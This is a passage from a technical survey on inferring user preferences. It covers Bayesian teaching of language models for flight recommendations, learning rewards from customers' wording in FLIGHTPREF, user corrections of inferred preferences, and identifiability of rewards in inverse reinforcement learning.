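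One likely reason for the difference is that the correct answer can vary after the same conversation history. In the two-feature example, when nine candidate users remain and the next choice is between flights G and H, five would pick H and four would pick G, and nothing in the conversation shows which kind of user this is. A model trained on correct answers therefore gets the same history followed sometimes by H and sometimes by G, and it needs many examples to learn that H is slightly more likely to be correct. The Bayesian Assistant recommends G every time, so a model trained on its recommendations gets a consistent answer to learn from, even though that answer is wrong for five of the nine users.

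With unlimited examples, training on the correct answers should be enough. The training objective favours accurate probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible model would learn the 5-to-4 split and could do slightly better than the Assistant, which does not always recommend the most likely favourite. The 15-point gap for Gemma therefore applies to training on a few thousand conversations. It is unclear how many more would close the gap. Qiu and colleagues tried adding examples and saw no significant improvement.

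They also tested two less interesting explanations for the advantage of Bayesian teaching, both on Gemma. One was that any wrong answers would help, by keeping the model from memorising its training data. To test this, they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Assistant's error rate over the five rounds. The resulting model scored 45%, far below the 61% of the model trained on only correct answers.

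Another possible explanation is that the Assistant passed on its correct prior to Gemma. To test this, the researchers trained Gemma on guesses from Assistants that started with the wrong prior. Gemma scored 71% when the Assistant started with Gemma's own expectations about users, and 66% when it started with the opposite of those expectations. A matching prior therefore improved the score by up to ten points, but training on even the worst-matched Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers.

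Neither control tests whether the teacher has to be Bayesian. The random errors in the first control made the lessons less consistent, but an assistant that followed a cruder rule, such as recommending the flight most similar to the last one chosen, would also give consistent lessons. Qiu and colleagues tentatively conclude that the benefit comes from the quality of the Assistant's predictions.

### Hotels and web shopping

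Training and the flight test used the same 624 users, though with different flights. The tuned models could therefore have learned more about this unusual population than about inferring preferences in general. The other two tasks in the table are a check on this.

Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses scores 76% on flights and 66% on hotels, although the Assistant itself does equally well on both. Some of the improvement is therefore specific to flights, but most of it carries over, since the untuned model scores only 37%. In flight tasks with two to eight features, some of them absent from the training conversations, the tuned models fall only moderately further behind the Assistant as features are added.

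Web shopping is a more demanding test. The products are real, with titles and descriptions, and each simulated user has goals such as a machine-washable shirt or a memory-foam bed. A text-matching formula scores each product against those goals. Nobody has a list of all possible users, so there is no exact Bayesian learner to imitate, and this is where a skill learned from flights would be most useful. Training on flights raised Gemma from 54% to 73%. Training directly on shopping conversations brought it to 84%, so direct training is still the better option when such data is available.

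The shopping results are less clear-cut than the flight results in two ways. For Qwen, the two kinds of training differed by only three points, which was not statistically significant. And the untuned Gemma and Llama models improved with feedback, by eight and nine points over the five rounds. Their failure to learn in the flight task may be partly due to the task itself, which represents preferences as weights on numbers and includes many preferences that few travellers have.

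### When the simulated user slips

Qiu and colleagues then made the simulated user unreliable by adding slip noise: with a fixed probability, the user picked a flight that was not its favourite. Every assistant got worse as the noise increased. At noise levels between 10% and 60%, Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses predicted the user better than the Bayesian Assistant did.

The Assistant does so badly because it assigns slips zero likelihood, so a single slip usually removes the true user from its list. At 10% noise, 41% of five-round series contain at least one slip, and at 30% noise, 83% do. In the version of the task that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, three random choices out of five cut the Assistant's final accuracy to 42%. The tuned model keeps no such list, so a contradictory choice presumably shifts its predictions without ruling anything out, although its training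 data contained no user slips.

An error term might close the gap. If the Assistant allowed for 10% slips, like the tolerant learner in the two-feature example, a candidate who fits four of five choices would be one eighteenth (0.05/0.9) as probable as one who fits all five. If no candidate fits all five, those who fit four would share most of the posterior, and the true user would probably be among them.

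If the assumed slip rate is the real one, the posterior is exactly right for these simulated users. An assistant that always recommends the flight most likely to be the favourite under that posterior will then do at least as well, on average, as any other assistant that sees the same choices. An assistant that did not know the slip rate could average over the possible values, but it would be somewhat less accurate. The result reported by Qiu and colleagues is evidence that language models are more robust to noise than a symbolic model that assumes there is none. They cite it as evidence for the broader claim that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models are.

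The tuned model's tolerance is still useful because nobody had to specify a slip rate or the form the errors take. But the range in which it wins is less impressive than it sounds. A user with 60% noise picks the favourite 40% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice, which leaves almost nothing for any assistant to learn.

### Five hundred human users

Another experiment used people instead of simulated users. Each of 500 participants first rated their preference for each of the four features on a scale of 1 to 5. They then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. They were told to follow the preferences they had stated, and they had at least 30 seconds to think about each choice.

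On average, only 60% of participants' choices matched the flight that their stated preferences would pick. About 40% of the data came from participants who matched in at least four rounds out of five. If all the mismatches were slips, the overall noise level would be 40%, well inside the range where the Bayesian Assistant does worse than the language model trained to imitate it. It also did worse than that model with these participants, and every assistant scored far below the nearly 80% that the best ones reach with simulated users.

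Some of the mismatches are probably not mistakes. The researchers turned each rating into one of the five weights, so a participant who strongly preferred both short and cheap flights got weights of −1 and −1, which imply that an hour is worth about $46. A participant who would pay $20 to save an hour and one who would pay $100 could both give these ratings, and both would sometimes choose a flight that the weights do not predict. The scale also cannot represent a preference for leaving around noon. The 60% therefore reflects how well a short questionnaire and a linear reward describe people, as well as how carefully people choose.

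The untuned models did surprisingly well with human users from the start but then did not improve. The human users' preferences were much more predictable than those of the simulated users, since most participants wanted cheaper flights. When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated users to those whose rewards matched ones the participants had stated, untuned Gemma scored about 60%, compared with 37% on the full set of 624 users. The model's prior helped it with this subset, though it had hurt its performance on the full set.

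*Agentic-Priors* (2026) builds a recommendation method on this kind of knowledge about what people usually want. A language model reads a description of the choice and estimates quantities such as how much the user would pay for a given improvement. The method converts these estimates into a prior over weights, and an ordinary Bayesian learner updates the prior as the user chooses. The learner uses a logit choice model, which allows for errors in the user's choices, as the Bayesian Assistant does not. On most of the datasets, a prior based on the task description alone worked almost as well as one that also used facts about the user.

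The tuned models learned from human users over the rounds, and those trained on the Assistant's guesses consistently beat those trained on correct answers. Their lead over the untuned models appeared only in some model families and was larger for participants who kept to their stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues also scored the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, using the participants' stated preferences to determine the right answer. Untuned Gemma began with the best score and got worse as it saw more choices, while Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses finished with the best score.

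### Beliefs inside the tuned models

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant without representing anything like a probability for each possible preference. One way to check is to ask the model about the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues had the tuned models rate these preferences, then computed recommendations from the ratings. For Gemma and Llama, the computed recommendations were right 72% of the time, nearly as often as the models' direct recommendations. For Qwen, they were right only 36% of the time, compared with 68% for its direct recommendations. What a model reports about a user can evidently be a poor guide to what it has learned.

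Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of the untuned Gemma 2 9B and its two tuned versions, after first testing their behaviour. In the fifth round, the version trained on the Assistant's guesses made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The latter's errors were also more scattered. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 48% to the Assistant's second choice and 26% to its last, compared with 52% and 17% for the other version.

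Next they trained probes, simple linear formulas that estimate the Assistant's current beliefs about each feature from the model's internal activations. They scored each probe by its divergence from the Assistant's actual beliefs, which is zero for a perfect match. Spreading the probability evenly over the five possible weights would give a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes reached about 0.25 on the model trained on guesses and 0.40 on the model trained on answers. On the untuned model they were barely better than the even spread. Both kinds of training therefore put information about the user into the network's middle layers, and Bayesian teaching put in more.

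A probe can find information that the model does not use, so the researchers edited the activations to test whether the model uses it. For a belief such as "this user likes long flights", they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held that belief most strongly. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the activations of a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 positions in the text. For comparison, they gave the Assistant the same belief, and its recommendation changed in about a third of conversations.

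The score is the average of two rates: how often the model switches to the right flight when the Assistant switches, and how often it keeps its choice when the Assistant does. A model that ignored the edit would score 0.50. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77, and random edits of the same size hardly changed its answers. The model trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

The 0.77 is good evidence that the inserted belief influences what the first model recommends. The 0.52 is harder to interpret because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and positions for the edit based on what worked on the first model, and the second may store the relevant information elsewhere. The second model must use some information about the user, or it could not have reached 61% in the flight task. When the researchers inserted the first model's version of a belief into the second, the score rose to 0.61,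 so at least part of the difference between the two models' scores comes from the beliefs themselves.

Another test measured how much agreement with the Assistant each model loses between its beliefs and its recommendation. The researchers fed the beliefs that the probes had found into the Assistant's decision rule and counted how often the result agreed with the Assistant. Agreement rose by only two points, to 86%, for the model trained on guesses, and by nine points, to 78%, for the model trained on correct answers. The first model was already making nearly full use of the beliefs that a linear probe can find in it, and most of its remaining disagreement with the Assistant came from imprecise beliefs. The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" in the paper's title refers to this result.

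To reach those beliefs, the tuned model appears to depend more on rereading the whole history of choices than on updating a running posterior after each round, which is the Assistant's method. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation the model could use at each point. When it could only pass information forward one round at a time, agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could use all the earlier choices together at the end, agreement fell only to 68%. Since agreement fell in both cases, neither process fully describes how the model works.

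The evidence is also strongest for a single model. Inserting a belief had a smaller effect on Llama trained on the Assistant's guesses, and about the same effect on Qwen as making no edit. Yet the same training raised Qwen's accuracy from 37% to 68%, so a model can become much better at predicting users even when these methods don't find a belief that it acts on.

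## Learning preferences from what people say about flights

A booking shows which flight a user wants, but not which of its features made them choose it. People often reveal this in how they ask a travel agent for a flight. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) point out that a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have called the same flight "the expensive flight", so the wording is evidence of what the customer cares about. The researchers built a learner that infers preferences from both the flight and the wording, and collected a dataset called FLIGHTPREF to test it. Qiu and colleagues later adapted the task, keeping the choices but removing the free conversation.

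### A booking game with assigned preferences

FLIGHTPREF comes from a two-player game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. One player is the customer and the other is the assistant. The researchers gave each customer a random reward function with eight weights on features such as airline, price, number of stops and arrival time. As in Qiu and colleagues' version, each weight took one of five values from −1 to 1. In the instructions, the researchers called these preferences "fake" and asked customers to pretend to hold them.

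In the first round, both players see three flights, and the customer describes the one with the highest reward. In each of the five later rounds, there are three new flights, and the assistant either picks one or asks for another description. A correct pick earns 25 points, a wrong pick loses 100 and asking loses 20. A random guess would lose 58 points on average, so the assistant does better by asking until fairly sure. Because points brought bonus pay, customers had a reason to reveal preferences that would be useful in later rounds, as well as to identify the current flight.

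The players wrote 2,568 messages in 813 games. Some messages only identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others describe much of the reward function, and many do some of each ("one stop that is short").

When people play customers with an assigned reward, the researchers know the weights, as they would with simulated users, but the sentences still come from people. With a simulated customer, the researchers would have to write the rules that turn weights into sentences, and a learner might succeed just by learning those rules. Robotics researchers still assign preferences to participants. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants compared robot movements according to assigned preferences, such as keeping clear of electronics.

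### The speaker and the listener

Lin and colleagues' learner relies on a model of the speaker. The model gives the probability that a customer with weights θ, looking at a set of flights O, will say u:

P(u | θ, O) = α P_action(u | θ, O) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)

P_action covers words that point to a flight, while P_reward covers words that describe the customer's preferences, whatever flights are on offer. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two, and the researchers used 0.5 throughout.

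Pointing has two steps, since the customer settles on a flight o and then finds words for it:

P_action(u | θ, O) = Σ P_refer(u | o, O) P_opt(o | θ, O), where the sum runs over every flight o in O.

P_opt is the logit choice rule. For P_refer, the researchers trained a neural network to predict which flight a message refers to. The higher the probability the network assigns to flight o given a message, the higher the model's probability that a customer would use that message for o. For P_reward, they trained another network to match messages with weights. Both networks build on BERT, an early language model.

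The listener then applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | u, O) ∝ P(u | θ, O) P(θ)

It starts with a uniform prior, which matches how the researchers drew the weights.

Lin and colleagues set β in the logit rule to infinity because customers mostly referred to their best flight. This assumes a deterministic user, which is plausible in a game where customers can look up their weights, but less so for real travellers. The assumption is also less risky here than for the Bayesian Assistant, which could rule out the user's true preferences after a single mistaken choice. The listener here has only a message that probably refers to the chosen flight, so a message about the wrong flight makes the true weights less likely without ruling them out.

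### "I'd like the JetBlue flight"

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. The options are a JetBlue flight priced at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, an American Airlines flight at 0.3 and a Delta flight at 0.2. Four customers are possible, all equally likely at first, and each can say only "JetBlue", "expensive" or "cheap".

A customer can point to the JetBlue flight by saying "JetBlue" or "expensive". Both words identify it equally well, so the customer says each with probability 0.5. A customer points to the Delta flight by saying "cheap". Customers describing their preferences usually mention what they care about most. The table shows what the listener believes after hearing "JetBlue".

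| Weights on JetBlue and price | P_action | P_reward | Belief from action alone | Belief from description alone | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 33% | 6% | 19% |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The JetBlue flight is the best one for the first three customers, so the action alone does not distinguish them. Based only on the action, the average weight on price is 0.17, and the assistant would lean towards expensive flights in future. But a customer who wanted an expensive flight would probably have said "expensive". Once the listener takes the wording into account, the average weight on price falls to about zero, while the weight on JetBlue rises from 0.67 to 0.77. Lin and colleagues also interpret the sentence to mean that the customer likes JetBlue and may still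 prefer cheaper flights when other things are equal.

The listener still can't be sure whether the customer likes JetBlue in general or just used the airline's name as a convenient label. Setting α to 0.5 treats the two explanations as equally likely for every message.

### How much the words add

The researchers tested the listener on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. After each message, they measured held-out accuracy on 1,000 random sets of three flights. Accuracy averaged 52.8% when the listener used only actions (α = 1), 57.8% when it used only descriptions (α = 0) and 59.1% when it used both. A learner with the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the rest would score 60.2%. These scores are not comparable with the Bayesian Assistant's 81%, because the Assistant had to learn about only four features and its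 input included the flight the user picked.

Even the action-only listener must infer the flight from the customer's words, and its network identifies the right one only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which the network was wrong, the full listener's lead over descriptions alone after six messages grew from two points to six. A booking site could avoid these errors by letting customers click on the flight as well as describe it.

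Adding actions to descriptions improved accuracy by only 1.3 points, though the gain was statistically significant. Modelling the speaker made a bigger difference. Two versions that inferred weights directly from words, without considering what else the customer could have said, scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

Some messages suit one kind of inference much better than the other. The action-only listener was 37 points more accurate than the description-only listener for "the cheaper the better", but 52 points less accurate for a long message that rejected two airlines, named two better ones and asked for long stopovers. An oracle that used whichever listener was more accurate in each round scored 62.9%, which is 3.8 points higher than always using α = 0.5. A learner that could recognise the type of message might achieve some of this gain, but probably not all of it, because the oracle chooses after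 seeing how each listener scored.

Descriptions help most at the start. Customers tend to mention their strongest preferences, so a single message can reveal the weights that decide most choices, whereas one choice among three flights is consistent with many rewards. Later messages often repeat the same preferences. A customer who says again that they reject American Airlines adds little information, but a choice from a new set of flights gives evidence about a new combination of features, including ones the customer never mentions. As messages accumulate, the full listener's advantage over using actions alone therefore shrinks, while its advantage over using descriptions alone grows. The evidence for the later rounds is thin, with fewer than 25 cases each at five and six messages.

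Lin and colleagues expect actions to matter more in complex settings, because people find it hard to put exact trade-offs into words. A traveller can easily say they like short, cheap flights but may not be able to say how much they would pay to save an hour.

### Vague commands and unknown features

Actions can also help a learner understand a vague message. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The command "Stay away" does not specify what to avoid, and a demonstrated path around the laptop could have several explanations, but together they often have only one sensible reading. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrites the command in full, for example as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are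 relevant, and training penalises any reward that changes when an irrelevant number changes.

The tests drew simulated users from a set of 242, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1 on each of five features. An earlier method that simply gave the command to the reward network needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. In a separate test with vague commands, the rewriting step recovered the intended meaning 76% of the time. A stricter version, which deleted every number marked irrelevant, did poorly because the language model sometimes marked the wrong ones. The penalty lets the method use the demonstrations to correct such mistakes. However, a program wrote the commands, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would interpret commands from people.

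*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses a simpler way to limit the damage from misread messages. Its method helps users choose a language model. A remark such as "I need a cheap model" adds a bonus to the models that fit, and a cap on the bonus keeps one remark from outweighing everything the learner has inferred from other feedback.

The FLIGHTPREF researchers chose the eight features in advance. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, instead asked GPT-4 to propose ten features that might matter to people choosing news articles. A Bayesian learner selected the most informative comparisons between pairs of features, and GPT-4 turned them into questions. The learner predicted people's article choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But open-ended questions, which people answered in their own words, worked far better than comparisons.

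### Letting people correct the learner

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, put the learner's inferences into words so that people could correct them. Each participant made 20 choices based on their own preferences, either between responses to moral dilemmas or between films.

A language model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices are far too few to determine 4,096 weights. The researchers therefore looked for a few features that people would recognise. They asked a language model for reasons to prefer each option in 100 sample pairs, then had it condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The model also judged which options ranked higher on each dimension, and a regression found the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best matched those judgements. The reward is linear in the ten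 dimensions, and a logit choice model gives the likelihood.

After each choice, some participants saw three statements that the choice suggested, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Someone who picked a quiet drama over a thriller for its characters could reject that statement. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could change it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers converted the responses to numbers, with zero for a removed statement, and averaged them to get a vector of corrected preferences, θ̄. The learner then finds the θ that minimises:

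−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term favours weights that make the 20 choices likely. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the corrected preferences, with a strength set by μ. In Bayesian terms, the estimate is the most probable θ under logit choice and a bell-shaped prior whose centre depends partly on the corrections. The corrections don't have the same scale as logit weights, so the researchers first rescale θ̄ to the length of the estimate from choices alone. One weakness is that a choice partly counts twice if the participant accepts the statement it produced.

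The participants' true weights are unknown, so the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the others. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to accuracy.

| Step | Dilemmas (450 people) | Films (449 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding five-level corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 |

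All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss is not. The largest gain came from using language to decide which features to consider, before participants made any corrections. The gains from corrections depend on choosing μ well. The table uses settings tuned on other participants. With the settings the website used during the experiment, corrections added 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and at most 0.5 for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. With the same settings, five-level corrections from simulated participants, who knew their own weights and made mistakes 10% of the time, added 5.7 points for dilemmas.

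Corrections helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated, much as the advantage of descriptions did in FLIGHTPREF. Corrections also pleased people more reliably than they improved predictions, so a user's approval is weak evidence that an inferred reward is right. With keep-or-remove corrections for films, participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes and rated its predictions as more accurate, although it predicted their choices no better.

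### Language models as listeners

A current system would probably use a large language model where Lin and colleagues used BERT. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such models give consistent answers about the same person. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of someone's preferences. They then asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, and how much the price of one flight would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the answers came from a single reward function, the price change would follow from the maximum prices for the two flights.

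For each model, no single set of values fitted all the answers. With the best-fitting values, the typical remaining error was 2% to 5% of the price for flights and 19% to 45% for hotels. In one to six of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options. These gaps remain in the average answers, so asking the same questions more often would not help. A learner that treats a language model's answers as direct measurements of the user's reward can infer a different reward just because the form of the questions changed. The study has no human answers to the same questions, so it can't show which form comes closer to what people want.

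### Assigned preferences and people's own

People may talk differently about preferences that a researcher has given them than about their own. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) criticise datasets that use stand-ins for the intended users. One example is a set of questions about photographs, partly inspired by the needs of blind people. Sighted workers wrote the questions after being told to stump a "smart robot".

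FLIGHTPREF's customers could read their weights off a screen, so they could easily mention the strongest ones first. Real travellers may not know their priorities so clearly, and their first messages might be less informative. The assigned weights also favour expensive flights as often as cheap ones, so customers had to state preferences that a real traveller would take for granted. A listener trained on their messages could mistake a real traveller's silence about price for indifference. Lin and colleagues suggest studying people's real preferences, with a prior that reflects common tastes.

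The game also rewarded customers for teaching the assistant. A traveller who only wants to book today's flight might say just enough to identify it, in which case the right α would be closer to 1 and the wording would reveal less about their preferences. Real requests can also include strict conditions. A sample request in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), which uses language models to choose flights, requires any Friday flight to leave after 12:30 p.m. A linear weight on departure time can't express that cut-off.

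Researchers can assign people a reward without showing them its weights. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants saw three robot movements that scored well under the assigned reward, then answered questions about what the robot should do. They could not read their answers off a list of weights, but they could misunderstand the reward, and their answers would then reflect something other than the assigned weights.

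De Vries and colleagues accept that artificial tasks can help researchers develop new ideas, but consider them unsuitable for measuring small improvements. By that standard, FLIGHTPREF is good evidence that wording can reveal more about a reward than the flight alone, but the 1.3 points gained by adding actions to descriptions might not carry over to real travellers. The participants in Handa and colleagues' study and in *From Weights to Words* had their own preferences, and language helped the learner there too. But those researchers could check only the predicted choices, not the inferred weights.

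## Recovering a reward from behaviour in a Markov decision process

In the flight tasks, a user's choice had no effect on the flights they saw next, but many decisions do affect later ones. Someone who drives to the office has different options there than they would at home, and may drive only to get those options. A learner that observes the drive has to work out whether the user likes driving or being at the office.

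### States, actions and discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of such step-by-step decisions. At each step the user is in a state s and takes an action a. They receive a reward r(s,a) and move to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The user wants the highest expected value of

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

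The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value when γ = 0.9, and about a thousandth when γ = 0.5.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and the value v(s) of a state is the total reward the user can expect from that state on. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a policy, or from a record of behaviour used to estimate the policy, whereas reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. The learner usually knows the transitions and the discount factor. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the best way of controlling a system.

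For example, a user might divide the day between home and the office. The state is where they are now, and the action is where they choose to spend the next hour. They can choose either place from either state, and they always get there. An observer who watches for long enough finds that the user chooses the office 80% of the time, whether they are at home or already at the office. The observer also knows that γ is 0.9.

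### What a perfect user leaves open

Suppose first that the user never errs and chooses the office every time. A reward of zero everywhere explains this, because every course of action then earns the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the user does and 0 for everything else explains it too, and further observation can't rule out either reward.

One can exclude the zero reward by assuming that the user takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If all actions were equally good, the user would then sometimes go home. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption and work out exactly what remains open. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state. A reward fits the behaviour if the user's own actions satisfy

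r(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] = Ψ(s)

and every other action gives a left-hand side that is smaller, by any amount. The learner therefore can't infer how good each state is, or how much worse the rejected actions are.

Watching the same perfect user in other environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), cited by Cao and colleagues, showed that if the reward depends only on the state, behaviour in a suitable set of environments determines it up to scale and an added constant.

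### What logit-like behaviour adds

In the introduction's flight example, a user's error rate measured how close each decision was. The same is true in an MDP if the user follows a step-by-step version of logit choice. In this version the user maximises the expected discounted total of reward plus a bonus λH(π), where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy in the current state. Entropy is highest when the user spreads their choices evenly, so researchers call such a user entropy-regularised. Their policy is

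π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(q(s,a′)/λ), where q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] and the sum runs over every action a′.

This is the logit formula with β = 1/λ, except that it uses q in place of each action's immediate reward, and q also includes the value of where the action leads. The value of a state is v(s) = λ log Σ exp(q(s,a)/λ).

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a plausible motive for the bonus. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing a connection would lose more time than the faster route saves.

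A zero reward no longer explains all behaviour, because it predicts that the user will choose home and office equally often, and the user with the 80% habit doesn't. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero-reward example has given the false impression that behaviour in an MDP can never identify a reward.

To see how much the behaviour does determine, note that the sum in the policy formula equals exp(v(s)/λ). The policy is therefore exp((q(s,a) − v(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

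r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

An observer with unlimited data knows the first term, but Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. For every such v, a user with the reward r computed from the formula will follow exactly the policy π.

The proof is short. With r defined this way, suppose the states really do have the chosen values v. Then q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and so

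λ log Σ exp(q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the equation that defines the value of a state. Kang proves that this equation has only one solution, so they are the true values, and the policy exp((q − v)/λ) is π.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values of the states.

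### Three explanations of one habit

For the user with the 80% habit, the missing information is the value of being at the office minus the value of being at home. Raising both values equally only adds a constant to the reward. The table shows three rewards that produce exactly this habit when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Each row includes a constant that makes staying at home worth zero. The last column shows how often a user with that reward would choose the office if γ fell to 0.5.

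| What the user likes | Value difference | Stay at home | Home to office | Office to home | Stay at office | Office share at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the office | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Being at the office | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 68% |
| Being at the office, but not choosing it | 3 | 0 | −1.31 | 3 | 1.69 | 55% |

In the third row, choosing home always gives the user a higher immediate reward, and the user chooses the office only for the reward in the following hour. No record of behaviour at γ = 0.9 could distinguish this user from the one in the first row, who enjoys every decision to go to work.

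The rows differ by what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole path, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do all the later ones, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The total reward changes by the same amount for every path from the same starting point, so the user has no reason to act differently. Replacing v by v + u in Cao and colleagues' formula adds u(s) − γE[u(s′)] to the reward, which is potential shaping with Φ = −u. For instance, the second row is the first with u = 1.54 at the office and 0 at home.

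Choosing between the rows requires an assumption that we can't test against the behaviour, because both rows fit it perfectly. If the reward depends only on where the user is, the second row is right. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state instead, an approach that Kang associates with Magnac and Thesmar. If choosing home always gives zero reward, the first row is right. Either assumption gives a unique answer.

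An assistant that only has to predict this user's behaviour under the same conditions can use any of the three rewards. Their predictions differ if the user becomes less patient, as the last column of the table shows, or if the transitions change. For example, if half of all attempts to be at the office failed and left the user at home, the user would still try to be at the office 80%, 67% or 51% of the time, depending on the reward.

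### Watching the user under two discount factors

We can also use the disagreement in the last column to find the right reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant. For the user with two places, the proof is only a few lines long.

Suppose that two rewards, r and r′, both explain what the user does under discount factor γ and also what they do under a different discount factor δ. Let g(s,a) be r′(s,a) − r(s,a), where a is the place the user chooses to go. Write Cao and colleagues' formula for each reward under γ and subtract. The policy is the same, so its logarithm cancels, leaving

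g(s,a) = w(s) − γw(a),

where w is the difference between the two value functions. In the same way, the behaviour under δ gives

g(s,a) = z(s) − δz(a)

for some other function z. Now compare the two starting places while keeping the destination fixed:

g(office,a) − g(home,a) = w(office) − w(home) = z(office) − z(home).

Call this common difference D. Next compare the two destinations while keeping the starting place fixed:

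g(s,home) − g(s,office) = γD = δD.

Since γ and δ are different, D must be zero. Then w has the same value c in both places, and g(s,a) = (1 − γ)c for all s and a. So the two rewards differ only by a constant.

The user's actual reward is easy to calculate when they behave the same way from both places. If they choose the office 80% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 68% at γ = 0.5, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.77. This fall equals the value difference multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5, so the value difference is 1.54 and the second row of the table is right. The calculation also shows why the discount factors should be far apart. If the second had been 0.89, the learner would have divided by 0.01 instead of 0.4, and a tiny error in the observed frequencies would have caused a large error in the answer. Cao and colleagues make the same point about larger MDPs, where the learner has to solve a system of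 linear equations that may be just as sensitive to error.

A test of the method used a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions. Starting from each of six random guesses, a program searched for a reward and a value function that together reproduced the user's policy. When given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, it reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly each time but did not find the true reward. When also given the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. The program had the exact policies both times, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure with one policy.

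The proof needs actions that affect where the user goes next. Suppose an employer decides each hour where the user will be, and the user chooses only between tea and coffee. The expected future value is then the same for both drinks, so it cancels in the logit formula under every discount factor, and the policy depends only on r(s,tea) − r(s,coffee). Adding 100 to the reward for both drinks at home would not change the user's behaviour. The learner can therefore infer which drink the user prefers in each place, but not which place they prefer. Kim and colleagues give an extreme case in which every action leads to a completely random state. Making one state worth 10 more than all the others then has no effect on behaviour.

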